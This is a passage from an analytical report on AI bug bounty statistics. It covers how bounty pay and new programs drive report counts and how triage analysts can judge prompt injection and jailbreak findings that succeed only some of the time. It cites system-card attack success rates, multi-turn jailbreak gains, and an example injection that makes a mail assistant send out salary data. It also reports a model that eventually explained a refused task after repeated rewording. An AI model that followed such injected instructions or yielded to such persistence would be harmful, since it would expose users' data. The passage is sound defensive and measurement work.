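HackerOne describes no control group of similar programs that kept their bounties unchanged over the same weeks, so a reader can't tell how many reports the programs that cut bounties would have lost anyway. For example, a program that normally receives 40 valid reports in 12 weeks might get 52, use up its budget and cut its bounties. If it then received its usual 40 over the next 12 weeks, its reports would have fallen 23% even if the cut had no effect.

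Several programs reduced or stopped payment after a surge in reports in 2026. Kommersant's *Баги от ума* (2026) reports that Google paused its open-source program in October, citing a rise in automated reports that were mostly invalid. Clubic's *L'IA menace le gagne-pain des chasseurs de failles* (2026) reports that HackerOne suspended submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, because AI-assisted research had produced more reports than the program could handle.

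The fall in critical reports is also hard to interpret because HackerOne doesn't say how many there were. Critical flaws are rare, and a program that goes from two critical reports to one shows a 50% fall.

### What happened when Google raised its rewards

In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bug bounty from $31,337 to $101,010. To study the effect, Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, counted vulnerabilities from January 2023 to December 2024, excluding duplicates, in that program and in two other Google programs that had kept their reward amounts.

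In the main program, the average payment per vulnerability rose 177% and the number found per month rose 37%, from about 35 to 48. The elasticity (the percentage change in findings divided by the percentage change in pay) was about 0.2. In the comparison programs, the number found per month rose 11%. The study did not find firm evidence that the higher rewards caused the overall increase, and the increase disappeared when flaws in Google's cloud products were excluded.

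The effect on the best findings was clearer. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional rose 211%, from 1.5 a month to 4.7, while the average payment for them rose 157%. That is an elasticity of 1.34, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 5.39. Established researchers found more of these flaws. A small group of highly productive newcomers also arrived, although the number of newcomers per month stayed about the same.

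The higher rewards also seem to have drawn researchers away from other targets. The share of findings in Google's ordinary applications fell 52% while the total number of findings rose 37%, so the number in ordinary applications fell by about a third (0.48 × 1.37 ≈ 0.66). Google had raised the rewards for these applications too, but by less than for its most sensitive ones. Researchers appear to have compared the rewards, so the number of findings in one product can fall because another product now pays better.

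### Researchers move to newly opened programs

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programs on HackerOne, using data up to February 2016. Most programs received the majority of their valid reports within weeks of opening, and the rate of new findings then fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch.

The paper attributes the decline to what researchers can expect to earn. Each further flaw in a program is harder for the same person to find, and the higher rewards for later findings don't make up for this. By the paper's fitted curves, a researcher's expected payoff at her tenth finding is about 35% of that at her first (10^−0.45) if she stays in one program, and about 155% (10^0.19) if she spreads her work over many. She therefore does better to move on, and a newly opened program is the obvious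 choice.

The reports that existing programs received are consistent with this. In the two simpler versions of the authors' statistical model, each additional program launched in a month was associated with 1.2 to 1.4 fewer reports to each existing program. Older programs lost fewer reports than newer ones, though the authors had expected them to lose the most. In the fullest model, the loss disappears once a program is about 16 months old (1.236 / 0.0755). The authors found only weak evidence that new programs with higher bounties drew away more reports. The model doesn't adjust for the time of year, so some of the losses could be due to quiet months that happened to have many launches.

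Nobody seems to have repeated this test on recent data. Wang and colleagues say they know of no work on how much researchers switch between programs. In their own data, very few people moved between Google's programs, before or after the pay rise, probably because the programs cover different kinds of software. A web specialist may likewise not move straight to chatbots. But when Google added new AI products to one of the comparison programs in 2025, the number of findings there rose, and most of the additional exceptional reports concerned those products.

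The rate of decline also matters for the bounty-cut study. If findings fall in proportion to 1/t^0.4, a program that cuts its bounties 12 weeks after opening would receive 48% fewer reports in the next 12 weeks than in the first 12, even if the cut had no effect. The expected fall is about 9% for a one-year-old program and about 3% for a three-year-old one. HackerOne doesn't give the ages of its 68 programs, so part of the 22% may be ordinary decline.

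HackerOne also reported that programs that had updated their scope in the last six months received over four times as many submissions as programs whose last update was more than 18 months old. This correlation may not mean that updates attract reports. Programs that revise their scope often may also be larger, pay more and respond faster, and a surge in reports can itself lead a program to rewrite its rules. Some of the difference may also be invalid reports, since the figure counts all submissions. Still, a program that adds a chatbot to its scope has just updated it, so many reports about AI products come from programs in the group that receives the most submissions.

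If many programs opened AI products to testing at the same time and no others followed, there would be a burst of reports and then a decline. Under the 1/t^0.4 curve, these programs would receive about half as many AI reports in the second year as in the first (2^0.6 − 1 ≈ 0.52). This may be one reason why HackerOne's 2025 and 2026 editions, if they are comparable, imply growth of only about 4% in the second year.

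The number of programs can also grow faster than the number of researchers available to test them. CNews reports that on Standoff in 2025, the number of programs grew 2.2-fold and registered researchers grew 74%, but accepted reports grew only 34%. Accepted reports per program therefore fell by about 39% (1.34 / 2.2 ≈ 0.61), compared with the 16% fall implied for AI reports on HackerOne.

### Pay and attention for AI flaws

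HackerOne reported that total rewards for valid AI reports rose 339% in the year to June 2025, while the number of such reports rose 210%. The average reward per report therefore rose about 42% (4.39 / 3.10 ≈ 1.42), compared with 4% for the average bounty across all types of vulnerability.

The average payment for AI findings could have risen without programs raising their prices. In Google's comparison programs, the average payment rose 76% while the published reward amounts stayed about the same, so a change in which flaws researchers report can raise the average a lot. On HackerOne, the share of AI reports classed as safety issues fell from 55% to 35%. If programs paid a constant $400 for a safety report and $700 for a security report, that shift alone would raise the average from $535 to $595, or 11%. A few very large payments could also raise the average.

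Even if the whole 42% were a genuine price rise, it would probably explain little of the growth in reports. Wang and colleagues found an overall elasticity of 0.2, which would mean about 9% more reports, and an elasticity of 1.34 for exceptional reports, which would mean about 56% more. Their estimate for flaws in Google's most sensitive products was 7.24, high enough to explain a 210% rise, but it rests on a handful of findings a month, and its confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4.

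Changes in the number of researchers probably mattered more. The share of HackerOne's surveyed researchers who work on AI products rose from 9% to 19% in a year, an increase that a later section compares with the growth in reports. These figures count each researcher equally regardless of hours worked, though among all respondents 31% spent one to nine hours a week on hacking and 29% spent 30 hours or more. The share also depends on how the question is worded. In the same survey, 41% said they were already testing AI assets as part of their work.

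In 2025, HackerOne surveyed 1,825 people who had all submitted at least one valid report since June 2024. The survey therefore leaves out people who tested AI products and found nothing that a program accepted. HackerOne surveyed 408 researchers for the 2026 edition, and notes that differences between years reflect independent samples. A change of ten percentage points between samples of well over a thousand is unlikely to be chance, but the kind of person who answers may also have changed.

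Pay and reports for conventional flaws often moved in opposite directions in the same year. The last column below divides HackerOne's change in total rewards by its change in valid reports.

| Kind of flaw | Valid reports | Total rewards | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flaws | +210% | +339% | +42% |
| Insecure direct object reference | +29% | +23% | −5% |
| Business logic errors | +19% | −5% | −20% |
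| Code injection | −1% | +10% | +11% |
| Improper authentication | −9% | −22% | −14% |
| Cross-site scripting | −14% | −7% | +8% |

Business logic errors, in which an attacker abuses a legitimate process such as refunds, are the clearest counter-example to the idea that reports follow pay. Researchers submitted 19% more valid reports of them for 5% less money. HackerOne concludes that programs undervalue these flaws. Researchers may still have had good reason to look for them, because the expected reward depends on the chance of being first to report a flaw as well as on the bounty. In HackerOne's survey, 58% named business logic as a weak point of AI tools, more than named any other kind of flaw, so a person looking for these errors competes with fewer automated searches.

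The number of reports also affects the average reward. When researchers find more of a familiar flaw, programs can pay less for each one, and many of the additional reports may be minor. Reports can therefore rise while average pay falls, even if researchers care a great deal about money. To separate the effect of pay on reports from the effect of reports on pay, HackerOne would have to publish what programs offered for each kind of AI flaw in each year, as well as what they paid.

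### Findings that researchers never report

Pay and new programs can make the number of AI vulnerability reports grow faster than the number of flaws. But researchers leave some flaws unreported, which biases the counts downward. Bugcrowd (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 people and found that 65% had chosen not to disclose a vulnerability because there was no clear way to report it.

That percentage is a share of people, so it doesn't mean that 65% of flaws go unreported. Somebody who withheld one minor finding years ago counts the same as somebody who withholds ten a year. The question also covered all kinds of software, and Bugcrowd sells the reporting channels that it describes as missing. Still, the problem probably affects AI products at least as much as others, since more than a third of the vendors in Piao and colleagues' comparison had no reporting channel.

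Withheld findings make a count too low and can also make its growth look too fast. When vendors open reporting channels, the count jumps even if researchers find no more flaws than before, just as it does when programs widen their scope.

In the Bugcrowd survey, 75% of respondents said hacking was becoming more about money than curiosity, but 85% said reporting critical vulnerabilities was more important than making money. If both answers are sincere, pay has more influence on which products people test than on whether they report a serious flaw they have found.

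### Whether cheap AI-assisted searching changes this

The expected-reward calculation assumes that researchers' hours are scarce. If a language model can search a product for a few dollars, a researcher can run it on both the login page and the chatbot instead of choosing between them. Pay would then have less influence on which products people test.

Some programs have received far more reports without any known increase in pay. Elastic attributes the surge in its reports to language models, which have made reports almost effortless to generate. The security company Wordfence pays for flaws in the website software WordPress, and it pays the same whether or not the researcher used AI. According to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), submissions rose 453% after October 2025, while the share whose submitters said they had used AI rose from 16% to about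 66%.

If the AI share in October was also 16%, every 100 reports became 553. Reports with declared AI use rose from 16 to about 365, and those without it more than doubled, from 84 to 188. Some researchers may not have mentioned their use of AI, or the program may have attracted more people for other reasons.

The strongest evidence that the link between pay and the number of reports has weakened comes from curl, which received reports at about twice the 2025 rate after it stopped paying for them. Based on HackerOne's study of bounty cuts, reports should have fallen. But curl is open source, so anyone can give its entire code to a model. People can usually reach a company's chatbot only through its website, often with a login and limits on use, so searching with models may have spread more slowly there. None of these companies has published separate figures for AI flaws.

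Pay still seems to influence where people spend their own time. In Help Net Security's interview, Sprague said that 68% of researchers in HackerOne's 2026 survey felt AI had pushed them toward more complex bugs with higher bounties. She also said that when more people compete to report a routine flaw first, each is less likely to be paid, even if the advertised bounty hasn't changed. In the retailer example, this competition cuts the chance of being first and accepted from 60% to 20%. So when searching takes less effort, the expected reward for easy flaws falls and harder ones become relatively more attractive.

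Some programs now make researchers pay to submit a report. The team behind Firedancer, software for running the Solana cryptocurrency network, requires researchers to destroy one unit of the currency for each report they submit for a bounty, even if it turns out to be a duplicate, according to Ng (2026), in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*. Suppose such a fee is worth $100 and the bounty is $1,000. A researcher who thinks her report has a 5% chance of being first and accepted expects $50 from the bounty, which is less than the fee, so she won't submit it. A researcher with a 25% chance expects $250 and will. Most of the reports that the fee deters would be invalid or duplicates, but for every 100 researchers with a 5% chance, the program would also lose about five valid reports.

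## Judging findings that do not reproduce every time

A researcher who reports a flaw first may still earn nothing, because the attack may fail when triage staff try it. Most conventional flaws are easy to reproduce. A request that returns a stranger's order will keep returning it until somebody changes the software, although flaws that depend on timing are an exception. An attack on a language model may work on only three attempts out of ten, so whether the report is judged valid depends partly on how many times the analyst tries the attack and how many successes the program requires.

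### Why the same input gives different results

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same output.

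Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test in which an open model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

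The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. How busy the server is can therefore change the answer one person gets when two tokens are almost equally probable. An attack's success can depend on a choice this close, such as whether the model's first word begins a refusal.

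Vendors could remove this variation, though answers would take longer. When Thinking Machines Lab made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same, but a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. The SGLang system also lets users set a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so they can repeat an answer exactly even at higher temperatures. A vendor with such a system could replay a researcher's successful attempt. The replay would show that the attack had worked once, but not how often it works with other seeds.

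The model behind a product can also change. Anthropic published a system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and one for Claude Opus 5.5 (*System Card*, 2026) three weeks later. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) followed on 9 November. A company that always used Anthropic's newest model in its chatbot would have switched twice in ten weeks, perhaps without telling the researchers who test it.

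A single product name can cover more than one model. According to Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, filters for cybersecurity and biology send some requests to an older model to answer. In one test of prompt injection in programming tasks, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the Fable 5.1 requests that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. If Anthropic adjusted the filter, the success rate of an attack on "Fable 5.1" could change a lot even if neither model changed.

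Changes to settings are easy to miss, even for professionals. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for Anthropic, had labelled some earlier results "without thinking", meaning the model answered without reasoning first. But Anthropic had changed the default for its latest models, so those models were reasoning in those runs.

Conversation history matters because a model reads the earlier messages before each reply. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported in 2026 that the success rate of jailbreaks against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% in tests with several turns. Anthropic's card describes a milder case where a user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept declining but eventually explained in prose how to construct one. An analyst who pasted only the last message into a new chat might have seen a plain refusal.

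OpenAI's GPT-5 biology campaign required the jailbreak to work "from a clean chat", so earlier messages in the chat could not affect the result. If the product remembers earlier conversations, an analyst may still fail to reproduce the finding in a new chat, because the analyst's account won't have the memories stored in the researcher's.

### The chance that an analyst sees a success

Let p be the success rate per attempt, the probability that one try of an attack works. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that an analyst sees at least one success in n tries is therefore:

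1 − (1 − p)^n

An attack that works on 10% of tries has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in 5 tries, 65% in 10 and 88% in 20. Two analysts can therefore follow the same instructions correctly and reach opposite decisions, and one who stops after five tries will miss the flaw more often than not.

The number of times analysts try each attack also affects published totals. Suppose researchers report 100 real flaws, each with a 10% chance of reproducing on any one try. If analysts accept a flaw after one success, they will confirm about 41 of the flaws with 5 tries each and about 88 with 20. A platform that moved from 5 tries to 20 would more than double its valid reports of such flaws, even if the products and the submissions stayed the same.

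### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that p is the same on every try and that one try doesn't affect the next. These assumptions fail if the analyst repeats the attack in one conversation, where the model can read its own earlier refusal. They fail too if every try uses the same seed on a system with repeatable output, because ten tries then give no more information than one. They also fail if a filter sends all the analyst's requests to one model and the researcher's to another.

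Readers can check the assumption against system cards that report results after one attempt and after many. The figures in the table come from Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, VentureBeat's report on the card for Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | Published rate | Rate from the formula |
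|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark, September 2026 | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark, September 2026 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

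The formula overestimates every time, and the gap is widest after many attempts, probably because some test scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If 63% of the scenarios for Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 7.5% per attempt and the rest could never succeed, the overall rates would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, almost exactly what Gray Swan found. Rounding explains part of the gap for Fable 5.1. The card's more detailed counts show 5 successes in 7,124 attempts, or 0.07%, and the formula then gives 1.0% after 15 attempts.

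Anthropic's programming test shows the same unevenness. The attacker, an automated tool from Gray Swan, made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios and succeeded on 9.26% of all attempts against Fable 5.1. If that rate had held in every scenario, the tool would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in all 40, but it did so in only 31.

An average from a system card is a poor guide to how often a particular reported attack will work. The benchmark estimates the chance that an attacker finds some attack that works, while an analyst triaging a report normally repeats one attack that a researcher has already found.

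The choice between counting attempts and counting scenarios can reverse a ranking. In Anthropic's test of models that operate a computer through its screen, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 2 times in 2,800 attempts, in 2 of the 14 scenarios. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 5 times, all in one scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore has the lower success rate per attempt (0.07% against 0.18%), but Opus 5 has the lower rate per scenario (7% against 14%). Anthropic attributes the difference in attempts to noise, and a difference of one scenario is no more reliable.

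Rates from different dates may not be comparable either. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes July figures for the same benchmark, in which attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The September figure was 4.8%, but Gray Swan had updated the benchmark in between, and the September card covers nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, so the increase doesn't show that the model became weaker.

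Few developers publish figures showing how attack success grows with repeated attempts. In a June 2026 VentureBeat comparison of four companies, only Anthropic did. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks, and Google and Meta gave no multi-attempt figures.

### Rules that require a minimum success rate

OpenAI's safety bounty requires an injection to work at least half the time, but the announcement doesn't set a number of attempts.

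Suppose a program applies a 50% rule by trying each attack ten times and requiring five successes. The table shows how attacks of different strengths would fare. The last column assumes that an attacker emails the injection to 1,000 people whose assistants all read it.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 tries | At least five successes in 10 tries | Expected victims among 1,000 |
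|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | Almost never | 20 |
| 10% | 65% | 0.2% | 100 |
| 30% | 97% | 15% | 300 |
| 50% | Over 99% | 62% | 500 |
| 70% | Over 99% | 95% | 700 |

An attack that exactly meets the requirement fails this check 38% of the time, and one that would compromise 300 people in 1,000 fails it 85% of the time. Ten tries are also too few to measure the success rate p accurately. If five of the ten succeed, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 24% to 76%.

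An attacker doesn't need a high success rate if failed attempts carry no penalty. Anthropic's card gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which requires no knowledge of any particular victim. An attacker targeting one person can also try repeatedly. If an injection works 10% of the time and the attacker sends a new email each working day, the chance of at least one success in 20 working days is 88%, provided the attempts are independent and nobody notices.

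Anthropic's browser test shows how much a 50% rule can leave out. It ran 10 attempts in each of 110 environments that contained a prompt injection. Without safeguards, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 29 times, spread over 10 environments. A rule requiring five successes in 10 attempts would have excluded at least six of those 10 environments, because five that met the rule and five with one success each would add up to 30 successes. The safeguards that Anthropic switched off are always on in the product, and it found that all the successful attacks were of low severity. With its strongest safeguards on, no attacks succeeded.

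There are still good reasons to have a threshold. An analyst needs about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing an attack with a 1% success rate work even once, and most programs could not run that many for every report. Engineers also need an attack that works fairly often to tell whether a fix has helped. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to be detected. A threshold also might not exclude a flaw permanently, because a researcher whose attack works 30% of the time can improve the wording and report it later.

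A fixed percentage ignores how much harm a finding could do. Under OpenAI's rule, an injection that succeeds 60% of the time and reveals a meeting's title could pass the reproducibility test, while one that succeeds 5% of the time and sends out payroll files would fail it. A program could instead require a lower success rate for more serious harm, and consider what the attacker loses with each failed attempt and whether the victim would notice it.

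A finding can also reproduce less often when it must meet several requirements at once. If a prompt in OpenAI's GPT-5 campaign got each of the ten answers 90% of the time, independently, it would get all ten in a single run only 35% of the time (0.9^10).

A threshold also affects comparisons between years. Suppose a vendor improves its model so that typical attacks succeed 45% of the time instead of 55%. Under the 5-in-10 rule, the share of such attacks that pass falls from 74% to 50%. Valid reports therefore fall by about a third, while the number of people an attacker can compromise with the same emails falls by less than a fifth.

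### Reporting the best of many prompts

A researcher usually tries many wordings and reports the one that worked most often. This overstates p, the wording's true success rate, because the best result is partly luck. Suppose she tests 50 wordings ten times each, and every wording really works 20% of the time. The chance that at least one succeeds five or more times is 81%. She then reports, in good faith, that this wording works half the time. When the analyst tries it ten times, the chance of five or more successes is only about 3%, though the chance of at least one is 89%.

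The remedy is to choose the wording first and then measure it with new attempts. The researcher should also report how many wordings she tried, so that the analyst can judge how much luck was involved.

Academic work on jailbreaks has the same problem. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) criticizes papers that report only the best version of an attack. It tests PAIR, an attack in which one model writes and revises prompts aimed at another, with three prompt templates. Against the open model Mistral-7B, the best template succeeded on 69% of the harmful requests, well above the average of the three. For 88% of the requests, at least one of the three templates succeeded. The best template's rate therefore overstates how often a typical attempt succeeds and understates what an attacker with all three could achieve.

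The definition of success can matter as much as the choice of prompt. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports the results of repeatedly sending unchanged harmful requests to models. The success rate was 100% when success meant only that the answer contained no refusal phrase, 50% when another model judged the content of the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. The paper concludes that one refusal doesn't rule out a harmful answer to the same request later, but leaves open how many of the additional successes are incoherent text that the judge let through. A program that checks only for refusals would accept twice as many of these reports as one that uses the model judge.

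Injections that cause an action are easier to judge, because either the salary spreadsheet reached the attacker's server or it didn't.

### Retesting after a fix

After changing something to stop an attack, a vendor normally asks the researcher to retry it. If ten retests all fail, the attack's success rate could still be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence, because an attack with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). An attack that worked on a quarter of attempts would reach about 250 of the 1,000 inboxes in the earlier example.

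Ten failed retests are stronger evidence that a fix worked if the attack often succeeded before. The table shows the chance that ten retests would all fail if the fix had done nothing, and the number of retests needed to bring that chance below 5%.

| Success rate before the fix | Chance of ten failures if the fix did nothing | Failed retests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30% | 2.8% | 9 |
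| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

A vendor needs to know an attack's original success rate to decide how many times to retest it after a fix. Ten retests are enough if the attack worked half the time, but nearly useless if it worked 5% of the time. A report that describes the attack only as working "sometimes" doesn't give the vendor that rate.

Even if the original wording fails in every retest, the flaw may remain, because a different wording could still work. Anthropic warns in its card that a model can resist known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. In the programming test, Gray Swan's older attack tool succeeded on 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5. A newer tool, which had trained for longer, succeeded on 90.93% in the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers the newer tool unrealistically strong because it had trained on the test scenarios. Still, a vendor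 that retested only with the older attacks would have greatly overestimated how well Opus 5 resisted the newer ones.

A fix may also lower an attack's success rate without stopping the attack. When Anthropic added a safeguard that checks incoming content for injected instructions before the model acts on it, the newer tool's success rate on Fable 5.1 fell from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts. But the number of scenarios in which the tool succeeded at least once in 200 attempts fell only from 38 to 36. After such a fix, a program with a 50% rule might reject most of these attacks, so its count of valid reports could fall sharply even though a patient attacker could still succeed in almost as many scenarios.

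### Reports closed as not reproducible

A report may describe a real flaw even if it was closed as Informative on HackerOne, or as Not Reproducible on Bugcrowd, because the analyst could not reproduce it.

Suppose a program receives 100 reports of real flaws, each with an attack that succeeds on 10% of tries, and 100 reports that are wrong. The analyst tries each attack five times and closes the report if no try succeeds. The program would close about 59 reports of real flaws along with the 100 wrong ones, so 37% of the closed reports would describe real flaws. With 20 tries per report, it would close about 12 reports of real flaws, or 11% of all closed reports. The proportions in a real program depend on how many reports are wrong and how weak the attacks are, and neither figure is public for any large program.

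The same arithmetic can distinguish bad luck from a change in the product. Suppose a researcher reports 12 successes in 20 attempts and the analyst then fails ten times. An attack with p = 0.6 fails ten times in a row only about once in 10,000 cases. More likely, the researcher's figures are wrong or something differed between the two tests, such as the model version, a filter, the account or the conversation history. The analyst should look for the difference before closing the report. If the researcher reported 2 successes in 20, ten failures would happen by chance about 35% of the time, so the analyst should try more times.

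If a vendor updates its model between the submission and the check, the attack may fail because the update removed the flaw or because the new model needs slightly different wording. In both cases the researcher found a real flaw in the version they tested, but the total of valid reports may leave it out, as it would a mistaken report.

### What a good report records

A few lines are enough to record the details an analyst needs to judge an intermittent finding, such as the mail assistant that copied a salary spreadsheet to an attacker's server.

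| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Product and model version, including any notice that another model answered | Web version of the assistant, with the model name shown in its settings; no notice of a switch |
| Date and time of the tests | 3 November 2026, 14:00 to 16:30 UTC |
| Settings | Reasoning on, memory off, default safeguards, temperature not adjustable |
| Conversation history | New chat for every attempt |
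| Exact input | Full text of the email, including the hidden part |
| Definition of success | The server received at least one salary figure |
| How the researcher chose the wording | Best of 25 wordings, then tested again from the start |
| Attempts and successes | 14 successes in 40 new attempts, with records of all 40 |

Fourteen successes in 40 attempts is a rate of 35%, and the true rate probably lies between about 22% and 50%. At a 35% rate, an analyst who makes ten attempts should see three or four successes and has only about a 1% chance of none. If all ten fail, the table lists the conditions to compare first. Records of the failed attempts are also useful because they show whether the model ignored the hidden text, refused openly, or tried to send the data and ran into a filter, and an engineer would respond differently to each.

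Programs could publish the same information in aggregate. For each year, a platform could give how many AI reports it closed as not reproducible, the typical number of attempts before closure, and the success rates that researchers had claimed. Readers could then estimate how many real flaws were missing from the count of valid reports.

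## Calculating what the figures say about prevalence

Scope, triage, pay and reproducibility each raise or lower the number of valid reports, and their effects multiply. For any one kind of flaw, the number of valid reports in a year is the product of five terms:

valid reports = programs × testing effort per program × distinct findings per unit of effort × share submitted × share accepted

Programs here means only those that receive reports of that kind, and testing effort is easiest to think of in hours. Distinct findings are different real flaws, so two researchers who find the same flaw add only one finding. Researchers submit some share of these findings, and programs accept some share of the findings submitted. That second share differs from the acceptance rate, which also falls when researchers send duplicates or mistaken reports.

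The table follows an invented platform over two years.

| Term | First year | Second year | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 100 | 150 | 1.50 |
| Hours of testing per program | 20 | 30 | 1.50 |
| Distinct findings per 100 hours | 4.0 | 4.6 | 1.15 |
| Share submitted | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |
| Share accepted | 50% | 60% | 1.20 |
| Valid reports | 32 | 99 | 3.10 |

Valid reports rose 210%, the same as HackerOne's figure for AI reports in its 2025 edition, although none of the five terms grew by more than 50%. The total rise is larger than the 135% sum of the individual rises because growth factors multiply.

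### The term that depends on prevalence

Of the five terms, only distinct findings per hour depends directly on how common the flaw is, and it also depends on researchers' skill and tools. Suppose 30% of retailers' chatbots would show a customer someone else's order, and a researcher who spends an hour on such a chatbot finds the flaw half the time. If she spends an hour on each chatbot she tests, she averages 15 findings per 100 hours (0.30 × 0.50). If better attack prompts raise her chance of finding the flaw to 75%, she averages 22.5, with prevalence unchanged. Without the better prompts, prevalence would have to reach 45% to produce the same rise.

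Findings per hour can also fall because people test more. If the rate of findings declined with hours of testing as it does with time in Maillart and colleagues' 1/t^0.4 curve, 50% more hours in a program would bring only about 28% more findings (1.5^0.6), and findings per hour would fall 15%. Someone who saw that drop might wrongly conclude that the products had improved.

### Reports per program

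Dividing the growth in valid reports by the growth in programs leaves the combined growth of the other four terms. For HackerOne's 2025 edition, this gives a 16% fall in AI reports per program (a factor of 0.84), but a 73% rise in prompt injection reports per program (6.40 / 3.70 = 1.73). Prompt injection was the only OWASP category in which reports grew faster than the number of programs, since the next largest rise in reports was 233% (3.33 / 3.70 = 0.90).

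The fall in the overall average came from safety reports. If 55% of AI reports in the base year concerned safety, as in the 2024 edition, safety reports per program fell 37% to 47%, while security reports per program rose 9% to 21%. The ranges reflect the two possible readings of HackerOne's 65/35 split.

The two-year figures from the 2026 edition and from Sprague's interview with Help Net Security instead show reports per program rising by a factor of 1.61 (3.22 / 2.0). A writer could cite HackerOne for either a 16% fall over one year or a 61% rise over two.

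Most of the disagreement comes from the 2025 denominator, which includes programs counted only because they had received a valid AI report. Each of these programs also adds at least one report to the numerator, so the two grow together. Suppose 1,000 retailers accept reports about their chatbots, but none lists its chatbot in scope. Researchers test 100 of the chatbots and find the same flaw in 30. By HackerOne's 2025 definition, the platform has 30 AI programs with one report each. A year later the flaw has spread, and researchers find it in 60 of another 100 chatbots. The platform now has 60 AI programs, again with one report each. Prevalence has doubled from 30% to 60%, but reports per program haven't changed.

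Sprague's narrower definition of a program allows a rough correction to the 2025 figure. If programs with AI in scope at most doubled in the year to June 2025, as the earlier comparison of the two counts suggested, valid AI reports per such program rose by at least 55% (3.10 / 2.0 = 1.55), whereas the broader definition gives a 16% fall.

The corrected ratio is still flawed, because the 3.10 includes reports sent to programs without AI in scope. HackerOne would have to exclude those reports before the ratio could describe the average program that invites AI testing.

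### Reports per researcher

The share of surveyed researchers who work on AI products rose from 9% to 19%, a factor of 2.11. Dividing the 3.10-fold growth in valid AI reports by 2.11 gives 1.47, so valid reports per AI researcher rose about 47%. Because HackerOne rounded both percentages, the true increase could be anywhere from 35% to 59%. This calculation also assumes that the total number of active researchers stayed the same. If that number grew 10%, reports per AI researcher rose about a third.

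The 0.84 and the 1.47 are compatible. If programs grew 3.70-fold and AI researchers 2.11-fold, the number of AI researchers per program fell to 0.57 of its earlier level. Each researcher produced 1.47 times as many valid reports, so valid reports per program fell to 0.57 × 1.47 ≈ 0.84 of their earlier level. On these figures, researchers became more productive, but not by enough to offset the growth in programs per researcher.

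Synack's AI testing missions grew by a factor of 2.20 in 2025, which gives a separate estimate of growth in testing effort. Dividing HackerOne's factor of 3.10 by 2.20 gives 1.41, close to the survey-based result. This agreement is weak evidence because the two companies' figures cover different clients, researchers and calendar years.

The 47% rise per researcher combines changes in hours per researcher, findings per hour, the share submitted and the share accepted, so it doesn't measure growth in findings per hour alone. The table shows how much findings per hour would have grown under three sets of assumptions about the other factors.

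| Hours per AI researcher | Share submitted | Share accepted | Findings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.47 |
| 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| 1.50 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 0.74 |

Nobody has published the numbers needed to choose between the rows. Modest changes in the other terms can make findings per hour rise, stay level or fall by a quarter. Even in the first row, better tools could explain the whole increase.

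Prompt injection is the hardest case to explain away, because valid reports per AI researcher tripled (6.40 / 2.11 = 3.03). But AI researchers were also shifting their attention to it. HackerOne reports that 82%, apparently of those who answered a question on AI skills, were developing skills in prompt injection. If AI researchers doubled the share of their time spent on prompt injection, valid reports for the same amount of time rose by a factor of about 1.5. Some of that increase may have come from practice, and some from staff labelling as prompt injection what they would earlier have filed as information disclosure.

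### Estimating the number of AI reports

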